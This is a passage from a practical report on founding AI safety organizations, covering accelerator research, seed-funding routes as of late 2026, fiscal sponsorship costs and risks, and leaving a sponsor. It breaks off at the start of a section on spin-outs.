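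The researchers compared companies that scored just above a selection cutoff with companies that scored just below it. These companies should be about equally good, so a large difference in their later performance probably comes from the program. Cash and office space alone had no detectable effect, but companies that also got the schooling did significantly better. The comparison provides little evidence about companies far above the cutoff, which include the ones most likely to succeed without help.

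*Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* (2020), by Benjamin Hallen, Susan Cohen and Christopher Bingham, similarly compared companies that entered early American accelerators with companies that almost got in. It concluded that many of the accelerators helped, and that this wasn't only because they picked good companies or lent them prestige. Interviews suggested that founders benefited most from talking to many mentors, customers and other founders in a short period, before committing to a plan.

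These results suggest that advice helps founders more than office space does. Constellation's residency has no curriculum, but its regular meetings with an adviser and its review around the fourth month somewhat resemble the Chilean schooling, as do Catalyze's mentors and Seldon's work on products. Working near others may also help founders more in AI safety than in Santiago, since a founder in Constellation's building can get comments on an experiment from specialists over lunch.

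Accelerators can also help by ending weak projects sooner. Sandy Yu, in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (2020), found that companies from accelerators raised less money and closed earlier and more often than comparable companies. She attributed this to founders learning sooner whether their company was any good. If Gooen is right that nonprofits carry on for too long, an AI safety program that ended weak projects sooner would help its participants, but its published results would look worse.

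All three studies measured commercial progress, which is much easier to judge than progress on an alignment agenda, so the findings apply better to programs like Seldon and 5050 AI than to an incubator for theoretical research.

### Why money raised is a weak measure

Programs like to report how much money their organizations have raised because the amount is easy to count and gives some indication of quality. Funders have some reason to be careful, so a team that can't convince any of them may well have a bad plan. But a first grant mostly reflects what donors expect an organization to achieve.

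The measure is also partly circular, because Catalyze introduces founders to donors and then counts the money those donors give among its results. A program could double its total by finding richer or less demanding donors, without improving any of its organizations. Counting investors' money adds another problem, because investors fund organizations they expect to be profitable.

Catalyze's 2023 targets included at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years. This is a better measure because papers are evidence that research took place. However, conference reviewers mostly judge whether a result is new and sound, rather than whether it makes AI safer. Luthien could also be very useful without publishing, if AI companies adopted its software.

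A fairer test would follow people instead of organizations, including some applicants who didn't get in. A program with 20 places could give 10 to its favorite applicants and draw lots for the other 10 among 20 people it considers about equally good. Three years later, reviewers who didn't know who had attended would judge each person's best work, wherever they had done it. Someone who lost the draw and did excellent research at Redwood would count as a success for the comparison group, because a program gains nothing by turning an excellent researcher into a mediocre founder.

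The main difficulty is getting enough participants. Suppose 20% of applicants who lose the lottery go on to lead useful research, and the program raises this to 40%. A study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take eight cohorts with 10 lottery places each. If the program raised the rate only to 30%, the study would need about 290 people in each group. No AI safety incubator is large enough to do this alone, so several would have to agree on the same measures and combine their results.

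Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would hardly lower the quality of those admitted if programs can't rank them reliably. MATS's application data only weakly predicted its mentors' later ratings, and founders are probably harder to judge than fellows. A program that doesn't want to use a lottery could instead record each applicant's score and follow those just above and below the cutoff, as in Chile. Catalyze could start by asking the people it nearly accepted in 2024 what they have done since, and having experts compare their work with that of the pilot's graduates.

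## Is money the constraint? Routes to seed funding

A founder who leaves an incubator with a partner and a plan still needs funding for the first year or two. In 2023, even good teams struggled to get it. By late 2026, the field's largest funder was offering up to $2 million to founders who hadn't yet set up a legal entity.

### The squeeze of 2022–23

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that had begun funding AI safety earlier that year, collapsed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Ajeya Cotra started making grants at Open Philanthropy that month and spent her first few months working full-time on applicants affected by the collapse, most of them academics.

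Money still seemed tight the following September. In a comment on Hobbhahn's call for more organizations, Thomas Kwa wrote that the Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring because it lacked funds and that FAR.AI would hire only one research engineer in the next few months. He later added that the value of these groups was too uncertain to say for sure that funding was the bottleneck.

Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety but had almost nobody to do it. She was the only person there who mainly funded technical research, and she hadn't opened a call for applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. In Open Philanthropy's experience, seed grants often led to complications that academic grants didn't, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. It therefore applied a stricter standard to paying someone to start an organization than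 to paying the same person to do a doctorate. It also had no settled policy on seed grants, so she had to think each one through from scratch.

More donations to Open Philanthropy would have done little for these founders, but two more grantmakers like Cotra might have helped them a lot. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made much smaller grants, did need donations. But Linch, one of its managers, guessed that even with twice the money, it would support more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations.

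Peter Favaloro, who also made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held the team back too much. But when he and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Founders may not have prepared proposals because the funder wasn't inviting any.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word submission and could expect a decision in roughly two months. New organizations were welcome to apply but faced a higher bar than other applicants. The open call ran from early 2025 until that April.

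### The routes in late 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, estimates what 13 funders give to AI safety. The figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

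The table shows the main funding routes for a new organization. Most of the details come from Manifund's bulletin. Catalyze Impact described its network of donors in late 2024, and the size of the British grants comes from *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

| Route | Size | Speed | What it asks for | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | A 15-minute application | Yes |
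| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 for 6–12 months | About 4 weeks | A 45-minute application | Yes |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Sometimes days | A public proposal | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | – | – | Closed in August 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund, its successor | Usually $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, longer at present | An online form | Yes |
| Catalyze's network | About $50,000–300,000 | Two rounds a year planned | Usually a place in its incubator | Unclear |
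| GTR AI Safety Fund, Berlin | Unpublished | First reply within 21 days | One to three pages and a CV | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Average $549,000 in the 2026 main round | Five months from deadline to results | A full application | Only for faster Speculation Grants |
| Lightcone Commons | Unpublished | About two months in the first round | One application, seen by many funders | Yes |
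| Halcyon Futures | Up to $3 million for a nonprofit | Unpublished | An email | Yes |
| Coefficient's Project Tailwind | $200,000 to over $200 million | "Rapid", with no fixed time | A track record, a proposal and a pitch | Yes |
| UK Alignment Project | £50,000–1 million | Unpublished | A research proposal | Second round expected in summer 2026 |
| AI Forge, US government | About $1.5 million for a year | Unpublished | A project led by a US university | Abstracts closed on November 6 |

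The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the best-known sources of small first grants, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, even as total funding grew. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of the fund's managers explains that they had other work they thought more useful. The grants this manager was most excited about also tended to create the most legal risk for the fund's host charity, because they went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. A new fund inherited about $0.9 million from the LTFF.

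BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, has taken over much of this work. By November 1 it had made 1,181 Rapid Grants, averaging just under $3,000, and 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging $59,000. Very little of that money could launch an organization. BlueDot's Seed Grants are meant to do so, but it hasn't published how many it has made.

SFF and Lightcone Commons run shared funding rounds, in which a panel of part-time evaluators ranks projects. At Lightcone Commons, each funder then decides which evaluators to trust and by how much. If two funders with $6 million and $3 million both want to support a $300,000 project, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 respectively. One application can therefore reach several donors, who don't each have to investigate it. Lightcone Commons charges funders 5%, which includes the evaluators' pay.

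The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has repeatedly recommended more funding than it estimated it would. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reported $34 million in recommendations against an estimate of $10–20 million, and the 2026 main round recommended $63 million against $14–28 million. But the chief executive of the company that runs SFF's rounds acknowledged that the 2026 process caused confusion and delays, and that some projects its evaluators recommended did not make it through the process. In October, SFF also withdrew an announced recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Hiring on the basis of a recommendation is therefore risky until the money arrives.

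SFF's Speculation Grants are a faster route to funding. About 40 people each have a budget of $400,000–500,000 and can approve grants between SFF's funding rounds. A founder who gets one is guaranteed a place in the next round.

**Government money.** Governments mostly pay for defined research projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for work on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks, and the institute later made 60 grants through the Alignment Project. A team could use one of these grants to produce its first result, but would probably need another funder to pay for hiring and setting up the organization. An independent nonprofit can use AI Forge only by working under a university.

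Six of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin take general applications, but they account for only 8% of expected giving in 2026. Another 38% comes from six funders that currently have no open application route. Among them, the OpenAI Foundation has never published a way to apply for AI safety money, and Macroscopic Ventures accepts emails but doesn't answer most proposals. The remaining 54% comes from Coefficient, and founders seeking its money have to fit one of its open calls or wait for its staff to contact them.

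### Project Tailwind

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, its first call for founders, on September 9, 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

- **Pre-seed:** $200,000–2 million, to last 9–18 months.
- **Seed:** $2–20 million, to last 18–36 months.
- **Scale:** $20 million to $200 million or more, for an exceptional founding team or an organization with a strong record.

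Founders first submit a short expression of interest. Coefficient invites promising applicants to send a proposal covering their track record, skills and plans, and then to a short pitch meeting. Especially strong candidates can skip the proposal. Coefficient aims to decide quickly after the meeting and pay soon afterward. Individuals can get pre-seed money without a legal entity, but seed applicants must have a legal entity or fiscal sponsor, or be ready to arrange one quickly. Public benefit corporations can also apply, though funding a company takes Coefficient longer.

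Coefficient has a list of projects it wants but will consider others, as long as they bear directly on catastrophic risks from AI. It automatically rejects applications that don't, along with any that its software identifies as AI-written. Such software makes mistakes, so it may reject some applications that people wrote. Coefficient also warns that it won't reply to every applicant.

The public form may not be the best route to funding. In *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, Coefficient Giving says it expects many of its best leads to come from its scouts, paid referrals, events and own networking. These channels could reach capable people who would never have applied, but they could also favor people the scouts already know. Such favoritism would be hard to check because Coefficient doesn't say who the scouts are or how they choose people.

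Coefficient doesn't seem to have published any Tailwind grants yet, so outsiders can't tell how many founders applied or how quickly it decided. Its best example of a quick decision came before the program, when it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after first talking to him. Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

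According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced models. The institute aims to develop precise, reusable ways of measuring AI risks. Spending the whole grant on one group of 30 would come to about $333,000 each, so the money presumably has to cover more than a single semester.

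In September, the institute had a plan but no research results. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will skip academic peer review to publish faster. Other mathematicians can still check the proofs, but they may not be able to tell whether a correct theorem makes any real AI system safer.

Coefficient could move this fast partly because it hardly needed to investigate a Fields medalist's mathematical ability. A founder without a public record will probably wait longer. Still, the grant shows that Coefficient no longer always needs months to fund a new organization. It has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator.

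### One team from pre-seed to seed

Suppose two researchers want to test a new way of catching AI agents that sabotage their users' code. While they still have jobs, they get a $15,000 Rapid Grant from BlueDot and use it to run a first experiment. The result is good enough for Coefficient to give them $800,000 in pre-seed money. A fiscal sponsor keeps 10%, leaving $720,000.

At the salaries in the illustrative first-year budget, an organization with two founders spends $40,000 a month, including computing and an office. Hiring an engineer adds $15,000 a month. The runway in the table assumes spending stays at the new rate.

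| End of month | Milestone | Money left | New monthly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The grant arrives | $720,000 | $40,000 | 18 months |
| 3 | The method works on a second model, and they hire an engineer | $600,000 | $55,000 | 11 months |
| 6 | Another group reproduces the result, and they apply for seed funding | $435,000 | $55,000 | 8 months |
| 8 | Coefficient approves $4 million, and they expand to ten people | $3,925,000 | $167,000 | 23.5 months |

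If the method fails in month three, the founders still have $600,000. They can spend a few months on another idea, which is what pre-seed money is for, or return what's left and go back to their old jobs. Both would be harder if they had already hired five people.

The team applies to Coefficient in month six so that a refusal in month eight would leave almost six months to find other funding. But most other funders with open applications make much smaller grants. After the sponsor's fee, the largest BlueDot Seed Grant would pay for only about three more months of work. SFF or Halcyon could give enough, although SFF's main round takes about five months. So a team that Coefficient turns down may have to shrink even if several smaller funders like its work.

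BlueDot's and Tailwind's funding ranges now meet at $200,000, the upper limit for BlueDot and the lower limit for Tailwind. A successful team can therefore go from a few thousand dollars to several million without anyone having to fund a large organization based on a proposal alone.

Very small grants can also lead to large organizations. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) gives the example of MATS, which got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. MATS had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time.

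### Are founders now scarcer than money?

Coefficient calls top talent the bottleneck to progress on its page about Project Tailwind. It is increasing its funding, including for competitive salaries. If capable founders still don't come forward, money can't be what's stopping them. But founders who apply and are turned down face a different problem, and they seem to far outnumber those who don't come forward.

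The best public evidence comes from grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund that gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026. It received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications. If those included all 33 winners, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the average grant size would have cost less than $1.8 million, or about 0.1% of what the 13 funders expect to give this year. Many applicants weren't founding organizations, and the bar for endorsement may have been fairly low. Still, it is clearer that these projects lacked money than that they lacked people.

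*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes how small projects seek funding. They apply to five funders, filling out slightly different forms with the same questions. Outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or will close next quarter without another $30,000. The big funders are better suited to large grants and people they already know.

Unusual research is also at a disadvantage. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy marked three of its 21 research areas as having a high bar and encouraged applicants to choose others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It said its choice of areas reflected what its evaluators knew about, not what was objectively most important. An applicant with an unfamiliar idea can do little to change what the evaluators know. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute have since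 received large sums for ambitious theory, though both have famous leaders.

The third possible shortage is of grantmakers. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, made a quick, low-confidence estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He said he had regularly seen plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait in a queue because nobody had time to look at them properly. He was urging readers to become grantmakers, but he still admires Coefficient and has no obvious reason to invent this about it.

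Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a grant program on Manifund, was skeptical of this claim in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 people and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially because many grants are renewals and many safety researchers work at companies that don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that creating a new organization takes far more time than renewing a grant to an existing one, and that it was more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working on safety if they had funding.

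How many grantmakers the field needs depends on how thoroughly they investigate grants. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund will give away about $40 million this year with one full-time employee. Coefficient is expected to give $1 billion, or about $13 million for each of the 75 people Manifund counts, a figure that includes a share of its operations staff. If the smaller fund's grants turn out nearly as well, Coefficient could fund more people by investigating less. Hazell thought funders were already less thorough than a year earlier. Less thorough funders risk another mistake on the scale of Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, and a fund with one employee is unlikely to notice every warning sign.

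EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, argues that the number of founders depends partly on how much money is available. Starting an organization usually means months of uncertain fundraising, while a job pays every month, so more people would try if early money were reliable. EA Funds adds that whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small. It was raising money for such grants when it wrote this, but the argument is sound. A funder can't conclude that founders are scarce until it has made founding reasonably safe for people who aren't already well connected.

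Money is no longer the main constraint for the few founders whom Coefficient is eager to support. It still is for many others, including some who might have become the next such founders. Coefficient may still be right to reject most of these others.

### When most of the money has one source

Coefficient's share of the giving in Manifund's bulletin is expected to fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. That drop may overstate how much funding has diversified, because some of the other funders share Coefficient's donors. Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, almost half, and contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons. BlueDot got a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025. A founder funded by all four might still have trouble if Moskovitz changed his mind about AI safety.

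Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient acknowledged that some good organizations have funding gaps because they want other donors and can't easily find them. Finding other donors is harder for organizations that grow rapidly. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Together, these grants come to about $58 million a year, more than the first round of Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient didn't renew them, few other funders could replace that money.

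Coefficient is spending so fast partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready for them. Much of the new money would come from AI companies. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company's pledge alone would be worth $75 billion at that valuation.

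Very little of the new giving from AI wealth may go to AI safety. Stan reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected this wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* guesses that AI safety had received less than $5 billion in philanthropic money in total by mid-2026. About an eighth of the projected $40 billion would give the field that much every year.

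A pledge of shares also loses value if the share price falls. If Anthropic's share price halved, so would the $75 billion, and donors who still held most of their wealth in the company would have less to give. An organization with ten donors is still badly diversified if they all own Anthropic shares. In 2022, FTX's grantees saw money disappear quickly because it depended on the value of one company. Anthropic's donors can avoid this by selling listed shares as soon as they are allowed to and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

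Selling would also reduce a conflict of interest. A nonprofit that finds something dangerous in Anthropic's models might lower the share price, and with it the amount its own donors can give. Some funders try to avoid such conflicts. Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient and its main donors get a stake in an AI or biosecurity company by investing in it, they by default give that stake to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the companies their policy work affects. An organization that plans to test or criticize AI companies has good reason to ask a donor whether the money is already in cash before accepting a multi-year pledge.

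## Fiscal sponsorship: starting under another charity's legal status

Founders who need legal status before they can accept seed money often start their organization as a project of an established charity, as Apollo Research and Timaeus did. This is quick and usually cheap for a team of five, but the project then depends on the sponsor's finances, rules and reputation.

### Who signs, employs and owns

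Suppose a foundation wants to give $1 million to a team under comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A. The sponsor is legally the grantee, as the Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information* explains, so it signs the grant agreement and receives the money. It also signs the lease and any contract with an AI company. Because the sponsor employs the team, it normally owns their code, data and papers, unless the sponsorship agreement gives those rights to the team.

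Under Model C, the founders' own legal entity employs the staff and owns the results, while the sponsor approves the work and passes on the foundation's money for it. Department of Bioregion, a US sponsor, recommends Model A for early-stage projects and Model C for established entities that want to run themselves. Model C can also suit a new nonprofit that is incorporated but still waiting for charitable status.

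The sponsor has to keep control of spending under both models. Donors get a tax deduction because they are giving to a charity, so the charity has to make sure the money serves its own mission. If it just forwarded the money as the donor wished, it would be a *fiscal agent*, an arrangement the Bush Foundation won't fund. The sponsor can also be liable for a project's mistakes. Mill Law Center, a law firm that advises nonprofits, has seen projects arrive wanting to "move fast and break things" without considering that they might break tax laws. Founders can expect to submit receipts and to ask before they hire someone or sign a contract.

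### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

Ashgro, which sponsored Timaeus, specializes in AI safety. Ashgro's *FAQs* give an independent researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy organization as examples of good candidates for sponsorship. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit, hosts a handful of outside teams. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* promises an answer within two weeks of the first call, though Convergence often declines because it lacks capacity.

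Rethink Priorities, Apollo's former sponsor, does more for its projects but accepts few. According to its *Special Projects*, it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects by the end of 2025. SparkWell, a program of the nonprofit Anti Entropy, takes projects for up to two years and prepares them for independence. Players Philanthropy Fund is a general sponsor with about 600 projects. It doesn't list AI research among its fields in Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*, so a founder would have to ask whether it accepts AI research projects.

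The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) instead helps university research groups with tasks such as buying equipment and hiring experts. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes these services as free. They are better suited to a professor who wants to stay at a university than to someone founding an independent organization.

| Sponsor | Fee | Minimum size | Notable services |
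|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | None published | Accounting, legal and tax compliance, online balance |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $100,000 a year | Payroll, tax filings, regular cash reports |
| SparkWell | 7% of money raised, at launch | None published | Mentoring, help setting up an independent entity |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits | $30,000 a year | Separate bank account that the project can view |
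| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | None published | Recruitment, work visas, events, management training |
| BERI | Free | None published | Purchasing and research support for university groups |

Most of these fees are below the 10–15% that Northeastern University School of Law gives as typical for Model A. Rethink Priorities' higher fee may still be good value for a team about to hire, since its staff directly recruited 42 of the 114 people who joined its sponsored projects.

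Founders should also check whether the percentage applies to revenue or spending. Suppose a team receives $1 million, spends $400,000 and then closes. A 7% fee on revenue would be $70,000 unless the sponsor refunds part of it, while a 7% fee on spending would be $28,000.

A sponsor's speed can matter more than its fee. In CS&S's *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees*, a sponsor commits to answering questions within one business day. A team that waits three weeks for approval to rent computing power could easily lose more than it saved by choosing a sponsor with a slightly lower fee.

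### When does independence become cheaper?

At a 7% fee, a project that raises $1 million a year pays its sponsor $70,000. An independent organization has to do the sponsor's work itself. Suppose this takes half of an operations manager's time, plus $40,000 a year for an accountant, an audit, insurance and legal advice. A full-time manager costs $120,000 with taxes and benefits in the illustrative first-year budget, so half of the manager's time costs $60,000 and independence would cost $100,000 a year. The project would save $30,000 a year by keeping its sponsor.

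Fiscal sponsorship and independence cost the same when the project's revenue equals the yearly cost of independence divided by the sponsor's fee rate. The table shows this revenue for several fee rates and amounts of extra management.

| Sponsor's fee | Half-time manager ($100,000 a year in total) | Full-time manager ($160,000 a year in total) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.0 million | $3.2 million |
| 7% | $1.4 million | $2.3 million |
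| 10% | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 14% | $0.7 million | $1.1 million |

At $200,000 per person, independence becomes cheaper than a 7% sponsor somewhere between seven and eleven staff. Hiring an experienced manager would raise that threshold. Cause IQ, which compiles tax filings, lists pay of $134,116 for Sawyer Bernath, BERI's secretary and director. Some sponsors charge large projects a lower rate, so a growing project can try to negotiate before it leaves. IDA, which sponsors documentary films, reduces its 7% fee for projects that plan to raise more than $1 million.

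File.Business' *Form 1023* lists a government fee of only $600 for the full 501(c)(3) application. One commenter in an online discussion of sponsorship put the extra work at about four hours, but Wegner CPAs' *Form 1023 and Form 1023-EZ FAQs* estimate 20–50 hours, which is more plausible for a first-time applicant. Only organizations that expect to receive no more than $50,000 a year, less than one researcher's salary, can use a shorter form.

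The wait for a decision costs much more. In early 2026, the IRS, the US tax authority, was issuing 80% of decisions on the full form within 191 days. Two founders who couldn't start work for 191 days would together lose just over a year of work, worth about $157,000 at the illustrative salaries, or more than twice the sponsor's fee. Most founders would lose less, because they could keep their old jobs while they waited. They can also ask for a faster decision if losing a pending grant would threaten the organization's ability to operate, according to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*.

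Founders can avoid most of the delay by starting under a sponsor and applying for their own status at the same time. If they apply within 27 months of forming the new entity, approval generally dates back to its formation.

In the UK, people usually call fiscal sponsorship *fiscal hosting*. The Social Change Nest is one host, and Rethink Priorities can employ staff through a British entity. A team that wants tax relief for donors in both countries generally needs access to a charity in each.

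### When the sponsor gets into trouble

In August 2025, Lil' Filmmakers, a youth project in Philadelphia, was supposed to have $170,000, but its sponsor didn't pay the staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank* (2025) reported that the sponsor, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers (FNC), had for years used some projects' money to pay for others. FNC closed its sponsorship program that December. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* later reported that 24 active projects had lost a total of $426,081, and that an organization with a budget of roughly $800,000 had closed permanently.

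FNC had sent Lil' Filmmakers monthly accounting reports, but its statements to projects were often out of date or wrong. An online balance like Ashgro's is only as accurate as the sponsor's books. A separate bank account that the project can view, like those at Players Philanthropy Fund, is better evidence that the money is there.

A sponsor can also close without losing anyone's money. Open Collective Foundation, which hosted more than 600 projects, announced on February 28, 2024 that it would dissolve. Strode (2024) explained in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024* that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems it needed, and couldn't afford to fix the problem. Projects could accept donations for 16 more days, according to Strode's email to them. They could have employees until the end of June and had to spend or transfer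 their money by the end of September.

At the IRS's 2026 pace, a project that applied for its own tax-exempt status on the day of the announcement could easily have waited until early September for a decision, more than two months after it had to let its employees go. Moving to another sponsor would have been safer. Acuay and Westdijk (2024) acknowledged in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* that many projects moved or formed their own charities, but many others had to stop work.

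Effective Ventures is the most relevant case for AI safety because it hosted BlueDot Impact, the Centre for the Governance of AI and 80,000 Hours. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) describes what he found when he became chief executive of its American charity after FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures had about a dozen projects but only one in-house lawyer, who had started a few months earlier and worked only for the British side. Some projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not paid, so they were using general funds that nobody had allocated to them.

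In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that it had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, and that it would end its sponsorship of all its projects over the next one to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave. They also differed in how much risk they wanted to take, but a lawsuit over one project's actions would cost all of them money. Robinson still saw a role for fiscal sponsors, and said some project leaders had told him during the crisis that joining had been a good choice.

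All three sponsors grew faster than their financial and legal staff could handle. FNC's revenue rose from $774,000 in 2019 to a peak of $4.76 million in 2023. Such growth is a reason to ask a sponsor for audited accounts and find out how many projects each finance employee handles, but it isn't proof of trouble. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* shows grants and donations rising from $75,000 in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023, as one would expect of a new sponsor that has found clients. An accounting professor told The Philadelphia Inquirer that financial difficulties are much less frequent at fiscal sponsors because they usually have strong controls.

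### Does sponsorship make people too cautious?

Even a financially sound sponsor can hold its projects back. Elizabeth (2023), in *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, argued that projects in one legal entity share legal risk and bad publicity, so the easiest way for the sponsor to protect them all is to take fewer risks. Projects also say less publicly, because the benefits of speaking are often vague while the legal danger is easy to see. Even if nobody objects to a statement, its author has to check with busy people who don't much care about it.

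Elizabeth's main example was a project leader at Effective Ventures who wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue and was told no. The leader later told her that the comments may have been too angry and that Effective Ventures might have agreed if pressed. Elizabeth couldn't give the details without identifying the leader, who didn't feel able to speak openly without consulting colleagues. The story is weak evidence that Effective Ventures suppressed something valuable, but better evidence that checking with everyone takes a lot of effort.

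Ozzie Gooen replied that Effective Ventures was an unusually bad case. His own group, QURI, had moved under Rethink Priorities to avoid hiring operations staff, and he hadn't seen similar problems there. Elizabeth answered that Effective Ventures had also approved things freely until a crisis, so a good experience before one is weak evidence. An anonymous commenter welcomed more caution after FTX, since one project's mistakes can harm a whole movement whether or not its members share a legal entity.

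Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez, who worked on sponsorship at Rethink Priorities, said the danger depends on the projects and the contract. In an arrangement called Model L, for example, most liabilities stay with the project. But she broadly agreed with Elizabeth's conclusion that sponsorship makes sense for short projects and new organizations, but probably not for several large ones together.

Robinson's account a year later supports much of Elizabeth's argument. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures restricted what staff and board members could say in public, partly because any legal costs would fall on projects that had no interest in discussing FTX. He thought the policy was too strict and had damaged trust, but he wasn't sure that having one was a mistake. He also expected that people who hired their own lawyers would have received the same advice to stay quiet. People at independent projects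 could have weighed that advice for themselves.

Before signing with a fiscal sponsor, founders of an organization that may need to criticize an AI company should find out whether the sponsor can block a publication, and whether the sponsor or its other projects take money from that company.

### Leaving a sponsor

A project under Model A can't simply leave, because it is legally part of the sponsor. Its leaders first need a new charity, another sponsor or a company to house it. They then have to move four things.

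**Staff.** Employees leave the sponsor and sign new contracts with the new entity, which must have payroll, insurance and benefits ready on the same day. Anyone whose work visa the sponsor arranged may need a new one before changing employers.

**Contracts.** The sponsor's name is on the lease, the software accounts and any agreement for access to a company's models. To move these to a new organization, the other party usually has to agree to a transfer or sign a new contract. An AI company that accepted an established charity's security and insurance may want to review the new organization's.

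The sponsor can transfer unspent grants to another charity, often with the funder's consent, but it can't simply give charitable money to a company the founders own.

**Intellectual property.** The sponsor has to assign the code, data and name to the new entity. If the new entity is a company, it generally has to pay a fair price for them, as Apollo did. Educopia's *Homeward Bound* warns that a project's original host may also expect a share of later revenue, especially if the host is a university.

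Leaving a sponsor takes longer than founders tend to expect. Sentient Futures, which works on animals and AI, took about nine months to leave the nonprofit Hive after the decision to separate. Balderson (2026), in *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, thinks three to five months is often possible if the new entity gets its nonprofit status quickly. Funders were still confused about which organization was which even after the teams understood the split. Giving What We Can also took about nine months to leave Effective Ventures, and had to set up charities in both the US and the UK.

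Sometimes a sponsor's decisions force a project to leave. In Educopia's *Field Notes on Transition*, leaders of the BitCurator Consortium, a digital archiving group, recall that it spent a year changing sponsors, partly because of proposed changes to its sponsorship terms. Founders can protect themselves by agreeing on exit terms before they join. The contract should cover who owns the results, how much notice each side must give, whether the sponsor charges a fee on money transferred out, and how quickly it must release the remainder.

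## Spin-outs: leaving an existing organization with a team

A spin-out starts inside an organization that hired its staff and paid for its early research, whereas a project under a fiscal sponsor usually arrives with its own leaders and agenda. When the team leaves, it has things that most new groups take a year or two to acquire. The founders already know how their colleagues behave when an experiment fails. Participants in Catalyze Impact's pilot, by comparison, had about two months to find a co-founder. The team's agenda has also produced results, so funders can judge those instead of a proposal, and the parent's funders often know the team.

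The parent organization owns much of what the team has built. The founders need the parent's consent to take some of it and have to leave the rest behind.

### METR and the Alignment Research Center

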